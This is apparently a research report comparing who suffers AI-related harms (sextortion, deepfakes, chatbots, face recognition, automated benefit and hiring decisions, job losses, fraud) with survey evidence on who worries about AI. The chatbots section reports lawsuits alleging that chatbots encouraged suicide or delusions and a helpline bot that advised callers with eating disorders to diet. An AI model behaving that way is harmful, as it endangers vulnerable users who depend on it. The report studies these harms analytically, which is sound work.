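Shame discourages victims from reporting, so a survey is a useful check on the age pattern. The ten-country research on image-based abuse found that 14.5% of adults had experienced sextortion, according to Missing Perspectives' *‘Sextortion’*. Men, younger adults and LGBTQ+ people reported it more often. In Australia, almost 16% of adults had received a sextortion threat, and men were again the more frequent victims, according to The New Daily's *‘You’re not alone’* (2024). Younger adults reported more sextortion even though lifetime questions tend to produce higher rates among older people. This is good evidence that the age pattern in the FBI's figures doesn't only reflect who complains.

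Most sextortion does not seem to involve AI, or at least not in a way that victims notice. The FBI doesn't publish an AI count for sextortion alone, but 1,764 (2%) of its 89,129 extortion complaints mentioned AI. The survey suggests a higher share. In the ten countries, 1.2% of adults said someone had threatened to share a deepfake video of them, equivalent to about one in twelve of those who had suffered any sextortion. Neither figure measures how often blackmailers used AI to write messages or pose as teenagers.

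### Chatbots

There is much less evidence about who is harmed by chatbots, and it comes from sources that measure different things. Company data cover users in distress, whether or not the chatbot contributed to it. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so these percentages represented roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people. Many of them would have been ill or in despair without ChatGPT, and it may have helped some of them. The estimates also don't separate users by age.

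Lawsuits give ages and personal histories, but they contain allegations, and lawyers choose which cases to bring. Two of the best known concern boys who died by suicide. In 2024, the mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters. In 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI, which denies responsibility for his death. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, over one 17-year-old and six adults, the oldest of them 48. Some of these cases involved suicide, and others involved delusions that the plaintiffs say ChatGPT encouraged. Nobody can calculate a rate of harm from such cases, but they are a reason not to assume that chatbots severely harm only children.

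Research has mostly looked at milder effects. In a four-week trial that OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab, 981 adults used ChatGPT daily. Those who used it most ended the trial lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. People who were prone to emotional attachment, or who trusted the chatbot more, tended to fare worse. The researchers randomly assigned people to different types of conversation, but participants chose how long to talk, so it is unclear whether heavy use made people lonely or lonely people used ChatGPT more.

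More is known about how adolescents use AI than about whether it harms them. In the Australian survey, 22% of respondents said they asked an AI for counselling about personal problems at least once a week, and about 12% said they told it about hurtful experiences that often. Boys sought this kind of help somewhat more than girls. Among those who had told anyone about online sexual abuse, more had told an AI (19%) than an authority (13%). Cubitt and colleagues did not measure whether the AI's answers helped or hurt.

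A user's illness can affect their risk of harm more than their age does. In one case in Richards and colleagues' study, a chatbot on an eating disorder helpline advised callers to diet. This advice might be harmless to most people but is dangerous to someone with anorexia. A survey that compared users only by age or sex would miss this difference, and few surveys have enough respondents with any particular illness to study them separately.

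### Automated decisions

Police forces, welfare agencies and employers use software to decide whom to investigate, pay or interview. The people affected did not choose the software and often do not know it exists. Researchers therefore cannot rely on a general survey to ask people whether an algorithm harmed them, and the evidence comes largely from cases where someone discovered the software's role.

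Robert Williams, a Black man living near Detroit, is one of the best-documented victims of face recognition. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested him at home, in front of his wife and daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Software had wrongly matched a blurry security-camera image from the shop to his driving-licence photograph. He spent about 30 hours in custody, and learned of the software's role only because a detective remarked that the computer must have got it wrong. Detroit settled his lawsuit in 2024. Richards and colleagues report that after three false arrests and one successful lawsuit, the city's police added safeguards to their use of face recognition but continued to defend the technology.

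All three people known to have been wrongly arrested in Detroit after a face-recognition match were Black. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology found in 2019 that many face-recognition algorithms produced far more false matches for Black and Asian faces than for white ones. That is a technical reason to expect unequal risk, but three arrests in one city are too few to show how unequal it is. If detectives don't tell a wrongly arrested suspect about the match, the suspect will blame a mistaken witness, and a guilty plea may prevent anyone from examining the evidence.

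The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score childcare benefit claims by their risk of error or fraud, and the model gave higher scores to claimants without Dutch nationality. Officials then checked the high-scoring claims without knowing why they had scored high. The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded repayments that often ran to tens of thousands of euros. Low-income families and those with a migrant background suffered most. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

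The model was only part of the cause. Dutch officials had also interpreted the law so harshly that a small error could cost a family its whole benefit, and human staff pursued the debts. But the scoring influenced which families faced that treatment, and for years parents could not find out why the authority had singled them out. Each family saw only its own letters, and lawyers, journalists and members of parliament found the pattern by comparing many cases.

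Comparison is even harder in hiring, because applicants rarely know who else applied. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued iTutorGroup, a company that hired online English tutors, over software that automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. According to the commission, more than 200 qualified Americans were rejected because of their age. One of them discovered the problem by submitting two applications that were identical except for the date of birth. The company offered her an interview only for the application with the more recent date. It settled for $365,000 in 2023 and denied wrongdoing.

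The iTutorGroup software applied a simple age rule, which is about the easiest kind of discrimination to expose. A system that scores applicants on hundreds of features might disadvantage older people without using their age, and changing the birth date on an application would not reveal it. In 2025, a federal judge in California allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective claim in *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit over screening software that many employers use. The judge did not decide whether the software had discriminated against them.

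Even an applicant who suspects an algorithm was involved may be unable to find out who made it. Richards and colleagues examined incidents in which people encountered AI while doing something else, such as applying for a job or shopping. In 25% of these incidents, one company developed the system and another used it, and in 32% nobody could identify the developer.

Opinion surveys cannot replace victims' reports. In *What's Privacy Good for?*, Gajavalli, Koizumi and Hasan (2025) asked 400 students what harms they would expect if AI inferred personal details about them and used these to choose job candidates or predict who would drop out of a course. Overall, women, older participants and non-white participants expected more harm. Their expectations may be well founded, but the study did not test whether any employer or university had treated them worse.

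### Jobs

Losing work to AI is also hard to observe. Employers may blame AI for redundancies they would have made anyway. When a company quietly stops recruiting junior staff, nobody can identify the graduates it would have hired, and the graduates themselves know only that they can't find a job. Economists therefore compare employment in occupations where AI can do much of the work with employment in other occupations.

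Payroll records provide some of the strongest evidence of job losses. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) followed millions of workers using data from ADP, the largest American payroll company. After generative AI came into wide use, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to the least exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The decline was concentrated in jobs where AI tends to automate tasks rather than mainly assist people.

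The comparison is between different workers at the same firm, so it accounts for shocks that hit a whole company, but it cannot rule out every other explanation. Technology companies, for example, had hired heavily during the pandemic, and higher interest rates then made them cut back, perhaps starting with junior staff. The pattern remained when the economists excluded technology firms, which weakens that explanation but does not eliminate it.

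Other studies found little or no effect. Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of their pay and hours. Chatbots had spread quickly through these workplaces, but their average effects on earnings and hours were close to zero. In the United States, the Yale Budget Lab reported in October 2025 that the mix of occupations had not changed unusually fast in the 33 months since ChatGPT's release.

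These results are less contradictory than they look. Workers in their early twenties are a small part of the labour force, so a serious fall in their employment could barely affect the average across all workers. Denmark's labour market also differs from America's, and the Danish study is better at detecting changes for people who already have jobs than at detecting jobs that employers never created. Most plausibly, any losses by 2025 fell mainly on young people trying to enter exposed occupations. None of the three studies goes beyond 2025, and AI has since become far better at the work they examined.

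### What incident databases can show

When there are no surveys or official counts, researchers often turn to collections of press reports. One of the largest is the AI Incident Database, where anyone can submit reports for editors to review. Richards and colleagues analysed all 962 incidents it held in March 2025, along with 4,743 related reports, and classified the people each incident affected. Members of the public suffered harm or a near miss in 39% of incidents, users of the AI system in 35% and vulnerable people in 34%.

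"Public" here means people doing things they can't avoid, such as walking down a street, visiting a hospital or applying to a government office. It also includes scam victims. "Vulnerable" covers people harmed because of a protected characteristic, poor people disproportionately affected by a system, and older people targeted by scammers. The groups overlap. A schoolchild might count as both vulnerable and public, since children can't avoid going to school. The 34% therefore does not mean that vulnerable people are a third of all victims.

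The database does not measure how likely vulnerable people are to be harmed. It counts events, not people, so one false arrest and one welfare system that wrongly penalised thousands of families could each be recorded as one incident. It includes alleged harms and near misses as well as confirmed injuries. It also lacks the population figures needed to calculate rates of harm. To say that vulnerable people suffer more often than others, a researcher would need to know how many vulnerable people there are, how many of them encountered AI and how many were harmed, including those no journalist wrote about.

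Newspapers favour surprising and controversial stories, and they do not report harms that nobody has noticed or named. Only a small fraction of press reports reach the database, almost all of them in English. A few contributors, most of them current or former editors, have submitted a large share. Richards and colleagues found seven incidents involving police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire by sound, and suspect that the number partly reflects the interests of a small team of editors. Another 41 incidents concerned Tesla crashes, which are dramatic, involve a famous company and lead to official investigations.

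Fraud gives a sense of how much the database misses. It held 962 incidents of every kind, while the FBI received more than 22,000 AI-tagged complaints in 2025 alone. Among the incidents with no known developer or operator of the AI system, Richards and colleagues found 44 attempted or successful scams, almost all of them using deepfakes. These scams differed from those behind most of the losses reported to the FBI. In many of them, scammers impersonated celebrities. One French woman believed she was in a relationship with Brad Pitt and sent $850,000 for his supposed medical treatment. Her case is good evidence that such a fraud can happen and of how it worked, but taking it as typical would give the wrong idea of who loses money and how much.

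## Who worries about AI

Pollsters have often asked people about AI's general effects on society or daily life, but seldom whether they expect criminals to use AI against them. The most detailed study of that question, *Perceived risk of victimisation by artificial intelligence enabled crimes* (Voce, Voce and Morgan, 2026), analysed the answers of 6,292 adult internet users in Australia. The Australian Institute of Criminology, a government research body, collected the answers in July and August 2024 as part of its annual cybercrime survey.

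### Fear of AI-enabled crime in Australia

About half of the respondents (51.5%) were worried that someone would use AI to harm them, and almost as many (49.7%) were worried about falling victim to a crime involving AI. Only 18.7% thought they were likely to become a victim in the next 12 months, while 31% thought it unlikely and the rest were neutral or did not answer. Worry was far more common than the expectation of harm, which fits the older finding that fear of a crime depends on its seriousness as well as its likelihood.

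Voce and colleagues then asked respondents whether each of 18 illegal or unethical uses of AI was common in Australia, and whether someone would use it to target them or a person they knew. Tracking people's location ranked first on both questions, with 52% thinking it common and 45.5% expecting it to affect them or someone they knew. On the second question, password cracking came next at 44.5%, and impersonating someone to get money or information from their contacts was at 39%.

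The paper describes answers to the second question as worry, but they are estimates of likelihood. The question also covers acquaintances, so a respondent could agree while feeling safe. This matters most for the comparison by age.

| Use of AI | Common: 18–34 | Common: 35–49 | Common: 50+ | Would target me or someone I know: 18–34 | 35–49 | 50+ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tracking someone's location | 47% | 54% | 55% | 37% | 48% | 50% |
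| Fake online identities to trick someone | 48% | 52% | 47% | 32% | 38% | 40% |
| Writing code for hacking | 38% | 43% | 37% | 30% | 40% | 43% |
| Faking an image or voice for blackmail | 44% | 45% | 38% | 31% | 37% | 36% |
| Using smart home devices to frighten or confuse someone | 32% | 30% | 20% | 28% | 30% | 27% |

People aged 50 and over were less likely than younger people to think most of these crimes were common, but more likely than under-35s to expect that they or someone they knew would be targeted. More of them expected hacking code to affect them or someone they knew than thought it was common in the country. This is partly because they more often answered "don't know" when asked which crimes were common. Those answers lowered the share who called a crime common, but did not mean that the respondents thought it was rare.

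The divide was clearer between people under 35 and everyone else than between people aged 35 to 49 and the over-50s. The two older groups gave similar answers about being targeted, and the figure for blackmail was slightly higher among people aged 35 to 49.

For six of the 18 uses, men were significantly more likely than women both to think the crime common and to expect it to affect them or someone they knew. The gap in that expectation ranged from 2.5 to 6 percentage points. For example, 41% of men and 37% of women expected someone to impersonate them or a person they knew in order to trick the impersonated person's contacts. The paper does not break down its more general questions about worry by sex, so it does not show whether Australian men worry more about AI crime overall.

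Among people aged 25 to 49, those with children at home were 5 to 8 points more likely to expect four of the crimes to affect them or someone they knew: grooming, sexual images of children, deceptive recruitment into forced labour or sexual exploitation, and location tracking.

People who used more than three AI apps were less worried about AI-enabled crime. About 24% of them disagreed that they were worried about it, compared with 17% to 19% of people who used fewer apps or none. Similarly, 40.5% disagreed that they would probably become victims within a year, compared with 26% to 30% of the others. But Voce and colleagues counted Google Maps, translation services and unlocking a phone by face as AI apps, so using many apps may indicate general ease with technology more than experience with chatbots. The researchers also point out that some people may avoid AI because they fear it.

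The sample matched the population on age, sex and place of residence, but some respondents came from panels that had not recruited at random. Voce and colleagues are cautious about extending the results to all Australians. The survey is also more than two years old, and opinion has since shifted considerably, at least in the United States, where it shifted most among young people.

### How wording changes the answers

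*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that asked randomly recruited Americans for their overall view of AI. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five, but by very different margins.

In a June 2026 survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 52% of respondents were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% were equally both. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reported that in March, 55% thought AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives and 34% thought it would do more good. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones by nearly six to one in Pew's survey but only 1.6 to one in Quinnipiac's. Quinnipiac's interviewers did not offer a middle answer, so many people with mixed feelings probably chose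 "more good."

The figures are higher still when surveys ask only about concern. In the same March survey, 80% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about AI. Only 55% expected it to do them more harm than good, so some of those concerned must have expected it to do them more good than harm.

Wording matters even more when the subject is human extinction. In a September follow-up, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Quinnipiac University Poll asked people how concerned they were that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, and 73% were very or somewhat concerned. But Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that when the magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters in May and June, only 27% thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct. Just 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.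 The polls covered different populations a few months apart, but most of the difference surely comes from the questions. People can reasonably be concerned about a catastrophe they consider unlikely, and "somewhat concerned" is an easy answer to give.

Roser mainly compares national totals, so the consistency he found does not extend to rankings of groups. When Quinnipiac asked about day-to-day life, for example, 48% of the oldest Americans, those born before 1946, expected more harm than good, against 55% of Generation Z, the adults born from 1997 onwards. But 30% of the oldest group gave no opinion, compared with 9% of the youngest. Among people who chose an answer, 69% of the oldest and 60% of the youngest expected more harm, which reverses the order. The oldest group was small, so its exact figure is unreliable, but a similar reversal could happen in any comparison where one group is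 much less willing to answer.

### Sex, income and education

American women were more worried about AI than men on most questions in the Quinnipiac University Poll of March 2026. Among women, 44% were very concerned about AI, compared with 32% of men. Women were also more likely to expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives (61% against 49%) and in health care (53% against 36%). The poll surveyed 1,397 adults, so a difference of about seven points or more between men and women is unlikely to be due to chance. In a separate Fox News poll of voters, women were more likely than men to favour slower AI development.

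The Australian results seem to conflict with this, but the two surveys measured different things. Quinnipiac's interviewers asked about concern and the overall balance of good and harm. Voce and colleagues compared men and women on how likely they thought particular crimes were, which is a poor measure of how much they fear them. Nobody has asked men and women in both countries the same full set of questions, so a real national difference is also possible.

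Lower-income Americans were more likely to expect AI to do more harm than good in their own lives. This was the view of 60% in households earning less than $50,000 a year, 55% in the two middle income bands and 41% in households earning over $200,000. The gap was wider for health care, where 54% of the poorest band and 29% of the richest expected more harm than good. General concern about AI varied much less. In the poorest band 40% were very concerned, compared with 31% in the richest, and there was almost no difference among the bands below $200,000.

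Whether less educated people are more worried about AI depends on the question. People without a four-year degree were more likely than graduates to expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives (58% against 51%), but graduates were more likely to be at least somewhat concerned about AI (86% against 77%). A lawyer, for example, might like using a chatbot every day and still worry about what AI will do to schools or elections.

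There is much less evidence on ethnicity. Quinnipiac's tables break down responses by party, sex, education, generation and income, but not by ethnicity, and Voce and colleagues compared only age, sex, parenthood and app use. In a small student survey by Gajavalli and colleagues, non-white participants expected more harm from AI that infers personal details, but this is at best weak evidence about the wider population.

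Americans' concern about AI differed more by political party than by sex or age. In March, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a similar gap in a September survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research centre. In that survey, 76% of Democrats, 54% of Republicans and 64% of all adults said AI was developing too quickly.

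### Young adults

Older research cited by Voce and colleagues found less support for AI among older people, but young Americans have since become much more negative. In 2021, 31% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. By June 2026 the figure was 55%, according to Pew results reported in Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026). It was 51% among people aged 30 to 49, so on this question young adults had caught up with everyone else and perhaps become slightly more concerned.

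Other surveys show a bigger difference. In February and March 2026, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 53% of adults under 30 took a negative view of AI's impact, compared with 32% of those aged 65 and over. Only 222 respondents were under 30, so the margin of error for that group is roughly seven points or more, but the 21-point gap is too large to dismiss as chance. Semafor reports that in a survey by Bentley University and Gallup, nearly half of adults aged 18 to 29 said AI does more harm than good, compared with almost four in ten of all adults. Gallup (2026) found that young adults' views of AI had worsened more than other people's since the previous year.

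Polls differ on which age group is more worried about the speed of AI's development. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that people under 30 expressed more concern than people aged 60 and over in the AP-NORC survey. But in a poll from late May, YouGov (2026) found that 28% of adults under 45 thought the pace was about right, compared with 18% of older adults. The polls used different age bands, and a 40-year-old counts as young only in YouGov's. Opinion may also have changed over the summer.

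Another possible reason is that AP-NORC recruits its panel at random, while people sign up to YouGov's panel themselves. Roser excluded opt-in polls from his comparison, and gives an extreme example of how they can go wrong. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3% did. YouGov's result on the pace of AI is far less implausible, but the randomly recruited surveys deserve more weight, particularly for young adults.

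Even among good surveys, the age pattern depends on the question.

| Question | Younger adults | Older adults |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI's impact is negative (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 53% (18–29) | 32% (65+) |
| AI will mean fewer jobs (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 81% (born 1997–2008) | 66% (born 1946–1964) |
| More harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 55% (born 1997–2008) | 58% (born 1946–1964) |
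| Very concerned about AI (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 35% (born 1997–2008) | 39% (born 1946–1964) |
| AI hacking code would target me or someone I know (Voce and colleagues) | 30% (18–34) | 43% (50+) |

Young Americans are clearly more pessimistic than older Americans about AI's effect on jobs, and probably about its overall impact, but they are not clearly more concerned about AI in general. In an Australian survey, young people were less likely than older people to expect someone to use AI against them, though the survey predates most of the recent change in American opinion.

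### Which groups fear what

Older people are more often the most worried age group about fraud and hacking than about other harms from AI. In the Australian survey, people over 35 were more likely than younger adults to expect AI to be used for hacking, creating fake identities, or impersonating their voice or face to get into their accounts. Older Americans are similarly more likely than younger ones to call scams a major threat. Men were slightly more likely than women to expect impersonation and hacking. Worry about personal data is widespread at all ages. A Pew Research Center survey (2026) found that majorities of Americans expected AI to put their personal information at risk.

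Surveys conflict on whether women or men worry more about sexual deepfakes. In the British survey mentioned earlier, women were more than twice as likely as men to fear becoming a target. In Australia, 34% of men and 29% of women expected someone to fake an image or voice of them or someone they knew for revenge pornography. The British result is the better guide to who fears appearing in a deepfake, because the Australian gap is much smaller and a man could answer yes to the Australian question while thinking of his wife or daughter.

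Fear of being fooled by a deepfake follows a different pattern. In the March Quinnipiac University Poll, 76% of Generation Z were at least somewhat confident that they could tell a real video from an AI fake, compared with 35% of baby boomers. Men were more confident than women (60% against 52%). Being confident doesn't mean that people are good at spotting fakes. Among Generation Z, 38% said they had shared a video and later found out that AI had generated it, compared with 18% of baby boomers, though younger people probably see and share far more videos.

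People's worry about their own jobs differs from their concern about jobs across society. Young adults are the most likely to expect AI to leave fewer jobs for people in general. The share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults are now just as likely as those 30 to 64* (2026).

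Workers were much less worried about their own jobs. Quinnipiac found that 30% of employed Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their job obsolete. The share was 26% among Generation Z, 34% among millennials and 35% among baby boomers, but the groups were small enough that these differences could be due to chance. Employed women (39%) were more worried than employed men (23%), and white-collar workers (32%) were more worried than blue-collar workers (22%). Graduates and non-graduates were equally likely to be concerned, but non-graduates were more likely to be very concerned (12%, compared with 7% of graduates).

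Only people with jobs were asked this question. It is therefore a poor measure of personal worry among the young people whose prospects AI may have damaged most, such as a 22-year-old who can't find a first job.

Liberals are now more likely than conservatives to worry that AI might wipe out humanity. In 2023, the two groups were about equally concerned, at 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives. The share has since risen to 61% among liberals and hardly changed among conservatives, at 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Yet Labow reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans considered it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. People may want control for reasons other than fear of extinction, such as preventing errors in hospitals or weapons.

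More Americans worry about people using AI to do harm than about losing control of AI. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 52% said they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so.

### AI use, knowledge and other explanations

As in Australia, Americans who use AI more tend to view it less negatively. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, 34% of heavy users had a negative view of AI's impact, against 47% of light users and 46% of non-users. Nearly a quarter of non-users were unsure, so the gap between non-users and heavy users was even wider among those with a definite answer. In a March poll by YouGov (2026), 62% of people who had seen AI used but had never used it themselves expected it to have mostly or entirely negative effects on society, compared with 47% of all Americans.

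The pattern is different for knowledge of AI. In Quinnipiac's poll, 50% of Americans who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. But the second group was more likely to expect AI to do more harm than good in their lives (61% against 54%). People who feel well informed may see both more serious dangers and more benefits. Respondents rated their own knowledge, so some may know less than they think.

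The relation between use and worry is different again when researchers compare countries. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings about AI outnumber negative ones in 34 of 37 countries that Gallup polled. But people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful about the future, according to *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026). Because countries also differ in wealth, politics and much else, heavy users can be calmer than other people in every country even if worry is higher in countries with more heavy users. National averages are therefore weak evidence of whether using AI reassures an individual.

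Groups within a country differ in several ways at once. Men use AI at work more than women do, graduates earn more than non-graduates, and young people say they know more about AI than old people do. To separate these influences, researchers would compare people who differ in only one respect, usually with a statistical model. Voce and colleagues instead compared groups on one characteristic at a time, as did the American pollsters, though the pollsters' tables still allow some rough checks.

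Self-rated knowledge cannot explain why American women are more worried about AI than men. Men were slightly more likely to say they knew a lot about AI, and people who said so were more likely to be very concerned. If only knowledge mattered, about 38% of men and 37% of women would have been very concerned, but the actual figures were 32% and 44%. Education cannot explain the gap either, because graduates and non-graduates were almost equally likely to be very concerned (39% and 38%).

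Differences in AI use probably explain only a little of the gap between women's and men's views of AI. In the Annenberg survey, light users were 13 points more likely than heavy users to be negative. Women and men differed by 12 points on Quinnipiac's question about daily life. For use alone to produce a gap that size, nearly every man would have to be a heavy user and nearly every woman a light user or non-user. The actual difference in use is far smaller, as 36% of employed men and 28% of employed women used AI in their jobs.

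Adjusting for AI use would probably widen the gap in opinion between young and older adults. Young adults are more familiar with AI, and familiarity through use tends to go with a less negative view, yet under-30s were the most negative age group in the Annenberg survey. If older people used AI as much as the young do, they might be more positive than they are now. This assumes that use and opinion are related in a similar way at every age, which may not be true. A student who has to use a chatbot to keep up with classmates may resent it more than a retired person who uses one to plan a holiday.

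Income and education are the hardest to separate. The gap in expected harm between the poorest and richest households was 19 points, and the gap between non-graduates and graduates was seven. This doesn't necessarily mean income matters more, because the income comparison covers only the two extremes, while the education comparison splits the whole population in two. Poorer people are also less likely to use AI at work. In households earning under $50,000, 11% of workers did so, compared with 62% in those earning over $200,000. Poorer people's pessimism could come from having little money, from having jobs in which AI is of no use to them, or from both. Only an analysis of individual respondents' answers could distinguish between these explanations.

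## Comparing worry with harm, group by group

Few surveys ask the same people which harms from AI they fear and which they have suffered. For most harms, comparing fear with experience requires combining separate studies, often from different countries and years. The table does this for eight harms. The last column shows how strong the evidence is for comparing groups, which can be weak even when the harm is well documented.

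| Harm | Who worries most | Who suffers it most often | Who suffers it worst | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scams in general | Older adults | Poorer adults and people of colour (US); young adults and high earners (Australia) | Over-60s in dollars, poorer households in hardship | Good |
| Fraud using AI | Over-35s, for most types (Australia) | Unknown, as victims often can't tell | Over-60s in dollars | Weak |
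| Sexual deepfakes of adults | Women (Britain) | Men at least as often as women in surveys | Probably women | Fair |
| Sexual deepfakes of children | Parents | Teenagers of both sexes; surveys differ on which more | Unknown | Fair |
| Sextortion | Over-35s, for blackmail using AI (Australia) | Younger adults, men, LGBTQ+ people | Over-60s in dollars; the worst threats may fall on children | Good on frequency, weak on worry |
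| Emotional harm from chatbots | Unknown | Unknown | Perhaps people already ill or in distress | Very weak |
| Unfair automated decisions | Unknown | Unknown; known victims include Black Americans, migrants and older applicants | Low-income migrant families, in the Dutch benefits scandal | Very weak |
| Lost work | Under-30s for jobs in general, employed women for their own | Probably people in their early twenties | Unknown | Fair, but dated |

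Fraud has the best data, so it is the best place to see how the choice of measure changes the answer.

### Older Americans and scams

In Gallup's survey, 80% of people aged 60 and over called scams a major threat, compared with 68% of those aged 40 to 59 and 51% of those aged 18 to 39. Yet the share who had lost money to scams in 2025 was about 6% in every age group. If harm means the chance of becoming a victim, older people's concern looks high relative to their risk.

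Older people also saw the consequences as more serious. Among those aged 60 and over, 85% thought the financial consequences of a scam were very harmful for the victim, compared with 79% of the middle group and 70% of the youngest. It makes sense to fear a large loss more than an equally likely small one, but a comparison based only on prevalence doesn't account for the size of the loss.

Expected loss takes account of both likelihood and size. It is the share of a group who become victims multiplied by the average loss per victim. Gallup interviewed too few victims to give reliable averages by age, but the FBI's complaint data put the average at about $38,500 for people aged 60 and over and $5,000 for people in their twenties. With a victimisation rate of 6% for both groups, the calculation is:

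- **60 and over:** 0.06 × $38,500 = $2,310 a year
- **20 to 29:** 0.06 × $5,000 = $300 a year

The older group's expected loss is 7.7 times as high. Gallup's youngest group includes people up to 39, so combining the FBI's figures for people in their twenties and thirties gives a closer match. Their average loss was about $8,500, which lowers the ratio to 4.5. That is still far above the 1.6 ratio for alarm, so on this measure older people's extra concern no longer looks excessive.

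The dollar amounts in this calculation are much too high because complaints to the FBI overrepresent large losses. The average loss across all complaints was $20,699, nearly five times the $4,371 that victims reported to Gallup. Only the ratio is useful, and it is accurate only if complaints inflate the average loss by about the same factor at every age.

About 6% of the FBI's older complainants (12,444 people) had lost more than $100,000. If victims report nearly all losses of that size, complaints would probably exaggerate the average loss more for older victims than for younger ones. But to bring the ratio down to 1.6, they would have to exaggerate it almost three times as much for older victims as for younger ones. A moderate difference in prevalence wouldn't change the result either. If younger adults were twice as likely as older ones to lose money, the ratio of expected losses would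 still be about 2.2.

A more basic problem is that a threat rating is neither a probability nor a sum of money. The 1.6 ratio compares the shares of older and younger people who called scams a major threat. Comparing the shares who did not, 49% of the youngest group and 20% of the oldest, gives a ratio of about 2.5. The first ratio also could never exceed 2, however much older people lost, because no more than 100% of them can call scams a major threat. The calculation therefore removes a reason to think that older people worry too much, but it can't show that they worry too little.

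The dollar amount lost is also a poor measure of hardship. Baby boomers hold nearly five times as much wealth as millennials, so a younger victim's smaller loss may take just as large a share of what they own. But a retired person has less time to earn the money back.

### Other ways of counting victims

Australian data show much larger age differences than Gallup's. *Cybercrime in Australia 2025* (Voce and Morgan 2026) reports on a survey of 10,593 computer users, part of the same annual series that asked Australians about AI-enabled crime. Online fraud had affected 17.9% of people aged 18 to 24 in the past year, compared with 8.4% of those aged 65 and over. The younger group was also about twice as likely to have suffered online abuse or harassment (38.6% against 18.3%).

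Yet under-35s were the least likely to expect trouble from most kinds of AI-enabled crime. For example, 27% expected someone to fake revenge pornography of them or a person they knew, compared with 33% of people aged 50 and over, according to Voce and colleagues. This suggests a gap between fear and harm, but the answers are not quite comparable because the questions about harm covered all cybercrime, with or without AI, and only the respondent's own experience.

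The Australian and American fraud figures may differ for several reasons. Voce and Morgan counted people who gave a fraudster sensitive information as well as those who lost money, and covered only online fraud, which misses some telephone scams. They also recruited from online panels, where young respondents sometimes answer carelessly. But a 2026 consumer survey, reported in Help Net Security's *The scam economy has found its AI upgrade*, supports the general pattern. Younger generations were victims more often, while victims aged 65 to 74 were the most likely to have lost money.

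A third survey, of 1,696 adults, suggests that worry about fraud and victimisation are both higher among older people, to a similar degree. AARP's *4 in 10 Older Americans Have Lost Money to Fraud* reports that 63% of people aged 50 and over rated their worry about fraud at 6 or more out of 10, compared with 55% of younger adults. In the older group, 41% said they had been victims, compared with 35% of the younger group. But the survey did not limit victimisation to the past year, so older people may have a higher figure even if their risk today is lower.

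### Sex, income and ethnicity

Men and women become victims of fraud at similar rates. In Australia, 12.0% of men and 10.8% of women had suffered online fraud in the past year, a difference that was not statistically significant. Men were slightly more likely to report online abuse and malware. American women's greater concern about AI therefore doesn't obviously match a higher rate of fraud among women, although the questions about AI covered much more than fraud.

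The results for income depend even more on the measure. In the United States, lower-income adults were victims of scams somewhat more often, but in Australia the rate of online fraud rose with income, from 10.0% of people earning up to A$18,200 a year to 15.9% of those earning more than A$180,000. High earners are more likely to be working, and the rate was 21.4% among people who owned or managed a small or medium-sized business. Voce and Morgan didn't adjust for such differences when they compared income groups, so their figures don't show that a higher income itself raises the risk of fraud.

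Hardship is a better measure than dollars for comparing rich and poor. Gallup found that 58% of scam-hit households earning less than $80,000 suffered moderate or severe hardship, compared with 46% of all scam-hit households. If about half of all scam-hit households earned less than $80,000, the figure for the richer half would be around a third. Poorer households would then be about 1.7 times as likely as richer ones to suffer such hardship after a scam.

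One woman in her thirties told Gallup that she had lost three months' rent, about $3,750, to a fake advertisement for a house. It was all that she and her former husband had saved for the move. An older investor who loses $38,500 adds ten times as much to the national total but may still have most of their savings.

Poorer people suffer more from scams, but Gallup found few or no differences by income, or by race and ethnicity, in the share of people who called the consequences very harmful. This doesn't show that poorer people underestimate the danger to themselves, because Gallup asked about "an individual in the U.S." and not about respondents' own finances.

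Worry and victimisation match better by ethnicity than by age, though not perfectly.

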